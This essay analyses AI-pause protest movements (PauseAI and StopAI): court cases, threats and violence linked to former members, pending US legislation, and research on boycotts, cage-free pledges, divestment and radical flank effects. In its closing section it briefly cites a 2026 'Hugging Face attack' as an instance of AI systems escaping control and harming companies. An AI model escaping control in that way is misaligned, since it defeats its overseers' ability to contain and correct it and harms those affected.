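In June 2026 the jury convicted Kaufmyn of interfering with a business, trespassing, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse. ynet's *הראשונה בעולם* (2026) reports that the jurors were not persuaded that the danger justified breaking the law. The SF District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors* notes that police had offered to let the protesters continue if they moved a few feet to the public pavement. The verdict doesn't show whether the jurors thought AI was dangerous, because they could have agreed with all her beliefs about extinction and still convicted her for refusing to move.

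The judge sentenced Kaufmyn, then 69, to 14 days in jail, of which she expected to serve about half. She began her term on 14 August, as IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* (2026) reports, and was probably the first person jailed for a protest specifically against AI. Khan (2026), in *AI Safety Protester Jailed as Political Pressure and Public Backlash Over AI*, condemned the sentence on behalf of a human rights group and called for peaceful protest to be protected.

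Kaufmyn's jail sentence brought StopAI more publicity than its arguments had. Only one news outlet, Gazetteer SF, came to the group's press conference on the morning she was due in court, but news of her sentence reached the Middle East, where Al Bawaba's *First person jailed for protesting AI is woman aged 69* (2026) covered it.

In December 2025, police again arrested Reichstadter, one of the other two defendants, for allegedly defying a court order to stay away from OpenAI, and a judge held him without bail. He was free by the time of Kaufmyn's trial and spoke at the press conference. The other defendant, Kirchner, missed a hearing on 21 November 2025. The judge issued a warrant for his arrest, and he was still missing when Kaufmyn's trial began.

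### Kirchner's disappearance and the attack on Altman's home

On the day of that hearing, OpenAI told its San Francisco employees to stay inside. According to an internal message reported by WIRED, a man previously associated with StopAI had "expressed interest in causing physical harm to OpenAI employees". Callers had told police that Kirchner was threatening to go to the company's offices and kill people.

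StopAI said that Kirchner had assaulted another member earlier that week for refusing him access to the group's money, and that he had renounced nonviolence. It expelled him, told the police that he might endanger AI developers, and warned security teams at the major labs. It also said it knew of no specific threat. In response, PauseAI US condemned violence and stressed that the two groups were separate.

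Both groups came under scrutiny again after 10 April 2026, when somebody tried to firebomb Altman's home. The 20-year-old suspect had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over two years. PauseAI said none contained an explicit call to violence and he had never been a member. StopAI said he had joined its online forum and asked whether talking about violence would get him banned. He was told it would, and he stopped posting months before the attack.

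Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher critical of both groups, told Goldman that apocalyptic talk can radicalise anxious young people even when nobody calls for violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warned against confusing violent extremists with people who campaign for regulation. One of StopAI's leaders argued that nonviolent protest gives frightened people an alternative to violence. None of this shows that either group caused the attack. Weiss-Blatt's concern applies to anyone who warns of extinction, including the lab leaders who signed the 2023 statement. It has little to do with whether protesters address companies or governments.

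| | PauseAI | StopAI |
|---|---|---|
| **Goal** | A worldwide halt to frontier development | A worldwide ban on AGI and the destruction of existing general-purpose models |
| **Addressee** | Mainly governments; also CEOs and chip suppliers | Governments, starting with the United States |
| **Place** | Labs, parliaments and lobbying offices | Mainly labs in San Francisco |
| **Legality** | Members must obey the law | Members may break the law nonviolently |
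| **Duration** | Until AI is safe and under democratic control, possibly forever | Permanent |

### What governments have done

PauseAI hoped that the international AI summits would produce a treaty, but governments, like the lab leaders, acknowledged the danger without agreeing to act on it. At the first summit, at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, the United States, China and 26 other countries signed a declaration that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. In Seoul the following May, companies made the voluntary promises that PauseAI later accused Google of breaking. In Paris in February 2025, the United States and Britain refused to sign even the closing statement.

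Countries race to develop AI too, which is the obvious objection to pressing governments. PauseAI agrees, and says this is why it wants a treaty instead of relying on national laws. It also thinks the United States, or even California, should act immediately. Its British branch adds that until somebody knows how to make advanced AI safe, every major power has an interest in enforcing a halt, since none would benefit from a system it couldn't control.

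If governments believe that, each does best by matching the others, as in one version of the two-lab example, and inspections may provide enough trust. If a government believes that its own labs can keep control, it will be tempted to cheat, and somebody will have to punish it. The IAEA can't do that by itself, so it reports violations to the UN Security Council. An agency built on the same model would be weakest against the United States and China, the two countries that matter most, because each can veto any penalty there.

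StopAI plans to win in the United States first, because the leading companies are there, and then help people in China and Russia resist their governments peacefully. It cites a 2023 poll in which 67% of Americans favoured limits on powerful models even at the risk of falling behind China. Because the poll covers only American opinion, it gives little reason to expect that protesters in Beijing would succeed.

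**Congress and the White House.** Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals before Congress in early December 2026, none of which had become law. All three would create a regulator within the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in how far they go:

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.
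- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the labs and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

The last of these could impose pacing by law, but none of the three would stop development outright. Senator Bernie Sanders went further. In August he urged OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to pause, as Khan notes, so even a member of Congress began by asking the companies. In September he and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development. That bill, which has not passed either, comes much closer to what PauseAI and StopAI want.

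The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027, which improves the prospects for regulation. But President Trump could veto a bill, so protesters may have to persuade the White House as well as Congress. Trump's adviser David Sacks dismissed Amodei's November proposals for legislation as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain.

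Some campaigners have looked for other public bodies to press. After getting no answer from Washington, Stop the AI Race marched to San Francisco City Hall in September. City officials can press state and federal politicians, but they have no authority over data centres elsewhere, where labs can train their models.

In November, four nonprofits asked a California court to order a freeze. Unlike a senator facing a march, the judge has to respond. But the judge can only apply existing law and has little power over labs in China.

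## What other movements show about targeting companies and states

AI protesters have only a few years of results to learn from. Campaigners against battery cages, genetically modified (GM) food, nuclear power and fossil fuels have pressed companies and governments for much longer, and researchers have measured some of the effects.

### What a protest costs a company

Companies rarely lose many customers to a protest. Danye Wang, an accounting scholar, tracked shop visits and card payments at more than 500 firms from 2018 to 2020 and found that consumer campaigns seldom succeeded (University of Iowa, *Study finds consumers usually ignore attempts to make retailers behave*). Wang concluded that shareholders, suppliers and regulators may have much more power over a company than consumers do.

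Investors do react to protests against companies. *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements* (King 2011) builds on a 2007 study by the management scholar Brayden King and the sociologist Sarah Soule. They looked at 342 protests against listed American companies that the New York Times reported between 1962 and 1990, and compared each company's share price with what the wider market would have predicted. Over the 26 days around a protest, the price fell about 1% further than expected. When they excluded protests that coincided with other company news, such as a merger or an earnings report, the fall was only 0.4%. They did not measure whether the companies then changed anything.

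Share prices fell further when the protest concerned workers or consumers, and when the newspaper gave it more space. They fell less at companies that had already been in the news a lot, probably because investors learned little from the protest. This is discouraging for people protesting at a lab like OpenAI. Newspapers write about it constantly and its chief executive has warned of catastrophe, so investors learn almost nothing new from a crowd outside the building. A resignation or a letter from employees is more likely to surprise them.

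King also studied 133 boycotts of 177 companies between 1990 and 2005. About a quarter won some concession, according to Kellogg School's *Boycotts and the bottom line* (2011). The target's share price fell by an average of 0.5% after the announcement and, if the boycott lasted, by 0.7% for each day of national press coverage. King included only boycotts that major newspapers had covered, so the success rate for all boycotts is probably lower.

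Boycotts seem to work more through bad publicity than through lost sales. *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (King, 2008) found that companies were most likely to concede if their reputation had recently declined and the press was covering the boycott heavily. Boycotts of companies near the top of *Fortune*'s reputation ranking received 4.4 times as much coverage as boycotts of unranked companies.

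Labs have reputations to lose, especially with the researchers they need to recruit. But the companies in these studies could often meet the activists' demands without serious harm to their business. In 2001, Jesse Jackson's Rainbow Coalition boycotted Toyota over an advertisement that Jackson said reinforced racial stereotypes. Toyota withdrew the advertisement and announced a 35% increase in its budget for spending with minority businesses. It could do both without other carmakers' agreement, and it kept selling cars. A lab that stopped training new models would be giving up its main business. The boycott research therefore gives more reason to expect success from asking a lab for a public statement, as Trazzi did, than from asking it to stop, as Reichstadter did.

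However, protesters may get only a statement. In *Keeping up Appearances*, McDonnell and King (2013) found that companies advertise their good works more after a boycott, and that those with good reputations are the most likely to do so. Companies can also do nothing, as Anthropic and DeepMind did during the hunger strikes. King told the Northwestern Institute for Policy Research that activists now target so many companies that a firm might do better to "wait it out".

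### Cage-free pledges and the laws behind them

In the past decade, animal welfare groups have won promises from more than 2,700 companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens, and more than 1,400 have done so, according to *Crunch time for cage-free* (Bollard and Buckland, 2025). The share of American hens living outside cages rose from about 13% to 45%. Bollard and Buckland worked for Open Philanthropy, which funds such campaigns, but they list many of the failures.

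The campaigners' own count looks even better. Sarfas, in *Global Cage-Free Egg Fulfillment Rate Jumps to 92%*, reports that companies had kept 92% of the pledges due by 2024. The count gives a small hotel chain the same weight as a supermarket giant. It also leaves out the many pledges due in 2025, when several of the largest American grocers missed their deadlines. Walmart and Kroger blamed a lack of demand, and Target blamed the price.

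Bollard and Buckland checked prices in Target's shops to test its claim that it could not afford to stop selling caged eggs. In Chicago, a dozen cage-free eggs cost at least $4.69, against $2.99 for the cheapest caged eggs. Neighbouring Michigan bans the sale of caged eggs, so Target had to stop selling them there, and it sold cage-free eggs for $2.99. Producers spend only about 19 cents more on a dozen cage-free eggs, so most of the difference in Chicago was probably profit.

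The fast-food chain Chick-fil-A abandoned its 2016 pledge to go cage-free by 2026, but it still follows state laws requiring cage-free eggs, according to Fox News' *Fast-food chain Chick-fil-A retreats from decade-old egg pledge*. Informa Markets' *Legal battles, consumer willingness to pay muddies US transition to cage-free production* reports that bans on selling caged eggs were due to affect nearly a quarter of Americans by 2026. The USDA, the federal agriculture department, points out that these bans also affect farmers in other states, who must meet California's rules if they want to sell there.

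Laws can be delayed too. Arizona's governor postponed the state's cage-free egg law by seven years. The grocery group Ahold Delhaize had also postponed its own deadline by seven years, so activists who had won its original promise had to campaign again. They spent a year protesting at its headquarters near Amsterdam and advertising during the Super Bowl. In March 2026 the company agreed to two-year targets and annual progress reports but kept its new deadline of 2032, according to Vox's *The real reason all of your eggs still aren’t cage-free* (2026).

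It is hard to say how much of the change the corporate campaigns caused. Faunalytics' *Tactics In Practice* cautions that companies may have made pledges because of new laws. Pledges could also make new laws easier to pass, since a company that has already changed its suppliers has less reason to oppose a ban.

Cage-free campaigners could win one company at a time because each company that keeps its pledge helps some animals, at a cost of pennies per carton. When Costco stops selling caged eggs, its suppliers' hens leave their cages even if Walmart changes nothing. A lab that pauses alone gives up far more, and people still face the danger from its rivals' models, so campaigners for a pause need nearly all the labs at once.

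Some lab promises do resemble cage-free pledges, because a lab can keep them without waiting for its rivals. It can give outside evaluators access, publish its safety tests or secure its model weights, and each of these makes its own models somewhat safer. Protesters can also check such promises against a deadline, as PauseAI did when it accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. If a lab promises to pause only if its rivals do too, protesters can't check that promise against a deadline while any rival refuses to join.

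### When public opposition moved governments

Germany's decision to give up nuclear power shows how quickly a government can turn against an industry. In 2010, Angela Merkel's government extended the lives of the country's reactors. After the Fukushima accident in Japan in March 2011, it shut the oldest reactors within days, and by that summer parliament had voted to close them all. The last three closed in 2023. The decision was expensive because nuclear power had supplied about a fifth of Germany's electricity.

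The Fukushima accident triggered Germany's decision to abandon nuclear power, but other countries kept their reactors. Germany had an anti-nuclear movement dating from the 1970s and a Green party that had grown partly out of it. An earlier government had already legislated for a phase-out, which Merkel had recently weakened. When the accident happened, campaigners already had a policy that the public knew.

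In Europe's dispute over GM food, scandals unrelated to the technology alarmed people. During the 1990s, mad cow disease spread to humans and dioxin turned up in Belgian chicken feed, which damaged trust in the officials who were vouching for GM crops. British supermarkets began removing GM ingredients from their own brands in 1998 and 1999, and the European Union approved no new GM crops from 1998 until 2004. Campaigners were pressing shops and governments at the same time, so it is hard to say which mattered more.

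Both cases support PauseAI's hope that a shock can move governments much further than years of lobbying, but they are less encouraging about a treaty. Germany could remove the risk from its own reactors regardless of what France did, and Europe could keep GM crops out of its fields while American farmers planted them. But a European ban on frontier training would do little to protect Europeans from a system that escaped control in California or Beijing.

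### Pressing companies to change the law

Climate activists face a problem closer to that of AI protesters, because greenhouse gases warm the whole planet wherever they come from. But every tonne of carbon dioxide that one country avoids emitting reduces warming slightly, while a country that pauses AI alone may gain almost nothing if a single system built elsewhere can cause a catastrophe.

From about 2011, American students urged their universities to sell their shares in fossil fuel companies, and the campaign spread to churches, pension funds and governments. In 2018 Ireland passed a law requiring its national investment fund to sell its fossil fuel holdings. Selling shares does little direct harm to an oil company, because another investor buys them. Many campaigners hoped instead to make the industry so disreputable that politicians would find it easier to regulate. World fossil fuel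 use kept rising, so divestment has not been enough by itself.

This tactic may work better for AI protesters if they appeal to leading researchers, who are harder to replace than shareholders. But a researcher who leaves one lab in protest and joins a rival continues the same work there.

*A Neglected Mechanism of Social Movement Political Influence* (2014) sets out the general argument for protesting at companies to change the law. Elected officials often hesitate to pass a reform because powerful institutions oppose it. Protesters can weaken that opposition by making it damaging to the institutions, which leaves politicians under less pressure to refuse. The paper supports this with five cases in which such pressure contributed to a change in government policy. Because all five are successes, they are evidence that the method can work but don't indicate how often it fails.

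Corporations and Health Watch's *Blacklisted Businesses* summarises a study in which politicians returned a larger share of a company's campaign contributions after activists boycotted it, apparently because they did not want voters to connect them with the company. Protests don't always make officials avoid a company, and PauseAI's did not stop the Pentagon from giving OpenAI a contract.

By late 2026, lab leaders were already asking for regulation, which is unusual for the targets of this kind of campaign. Protesters no longer needed to persuade them to accept a law in principle, but could still press them to support a stronger one or to stop lobbying against particular clauses.

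### Disruptive tactics and the radical flank

A movement's most extreme groups can make its moderates look more reasonable or discredit the whole cause. Sociologists call either result a radical flank effect. Herbert Haines, who coined the term, studied donations made between 1952 and 1970 to seven major American civil rights organisations. Waging Nonviolence (2022) cites his work as evidence that radical action can increase support for moderates.

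In November 2022, the British group Just Stop Oil disrupted traffic on the M25, the motorway around London. Researchers surveyed 1,415 members of the public about Friends of the Earth, an older and more moderate environmental group. *Radical tactics can increase support for more moderate groups* reports that people who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also became more supportive of Friends of the Earth and identified with it more. Support for climate policies rose as well, but the researchers attributed most of that to the COP27 climate summit, held at the same time.

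The survey matched earlier experiments by Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg, who showed 2,772 people online descriptions of animal rights or climate movements. Adding a radical group raised support for the moderate one, and this effect came from radical tactics rather than radical goals. A group that holds marches looks less extreme beside one that destroys property.

Backlash against radical protests usually falls on the radicals themselves. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) covers two experiments, one with 178 Australian psychology students and one with a politically representative sample of 511 people in Britain. Participants read about either a peaceful rally or a protest where activists blockaded property and sprayed it with paint. The disruptive protest turned people against the activists, but the researchers found no evidence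 that it reduced support for climate action. A review in *Nature* reached a similar conclusion about climate policy, according to American University's *How Effective are Climate Protests at Swaying Policy* (2023).

All of these experiments and surveys measured attitudes. In *Radical Flank Effect Survey Questions*, for example, respondents rate on a seven-point scale whether the British government should stop granting new oil and gas licences. Labour won the 2024 election after promising to do that, but the survey can't show whether Just Stop Oil influenced the promise.

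The findings suggest that StopAI's blockades might have made PauseAI look more moderate. But people would have to know that the two groups are separate, and few have heard of either. Friends of the Earth, by contrast, had been well known in Britain for decades before Just Stop Oil existed. PauseAI also asks for much more than Friends of the Earth does, so the comparison with StopAI might help someone with a milder proposal more. For example, a lab leader who wants to slow down by a few weeks can look very reasonable next to people who want every existing model destroyed.

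### Consensus and visible harm

Critics of PauseAI have argued that copying climate activists is premature, and one compared it to holding an Extinction Rebellion protest in the mid-nineteenth century. When Just Stop Oil blocked a road, drivers were angry, but most already knew that scientists considered climate change real and dangerous, and many had seen floods or heatwaves on the news. AI researchers disagree about how likely a catastrophe is, and nobody has seen one. Critics therefore think a passer-by at a blockade of an AI company would see only a few people predicting the end of the world.

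In the European dispute over GM food, distrust of regulators was enough to make governments restrict the crops, although scientists had not agreed that they were harmful and no disaster had involved them. This should encourage AI protesters but also worry them, because a public that acts without good evidence could just as easily ban the wrong thing. Climate activists, by contrast, have had scientific consensus for decades and still haven't stopped emissions from rising.

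The events of 2026 weakened the critics' point about visible harm, because the Hugging Face attack gave protesters a real example of AI systems escaping control. But the harm was far less visible than at Fukushima. The victims were companies, most people noticed no effect on their own lives, and OpenAI resumed training. The incident is a strong argument for better containment and outside testing, but a sceptic can accept that argument without believing that AI might cause human extinction.

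The objection about consensus has weakened less. Protesters can now quote the heads of several labs and many of their employees, which is more than climate activists ever got from the oil industry. Yet most of these people agree only that AI is dangerous enough to justify slowing down or having the ability to slow down. Climate scientists agreed both that warming was dangerous and that emissions had to fall. A protester who quotes Amodei on AI's dangers still has to explain why he is wrong to oppose a pause.
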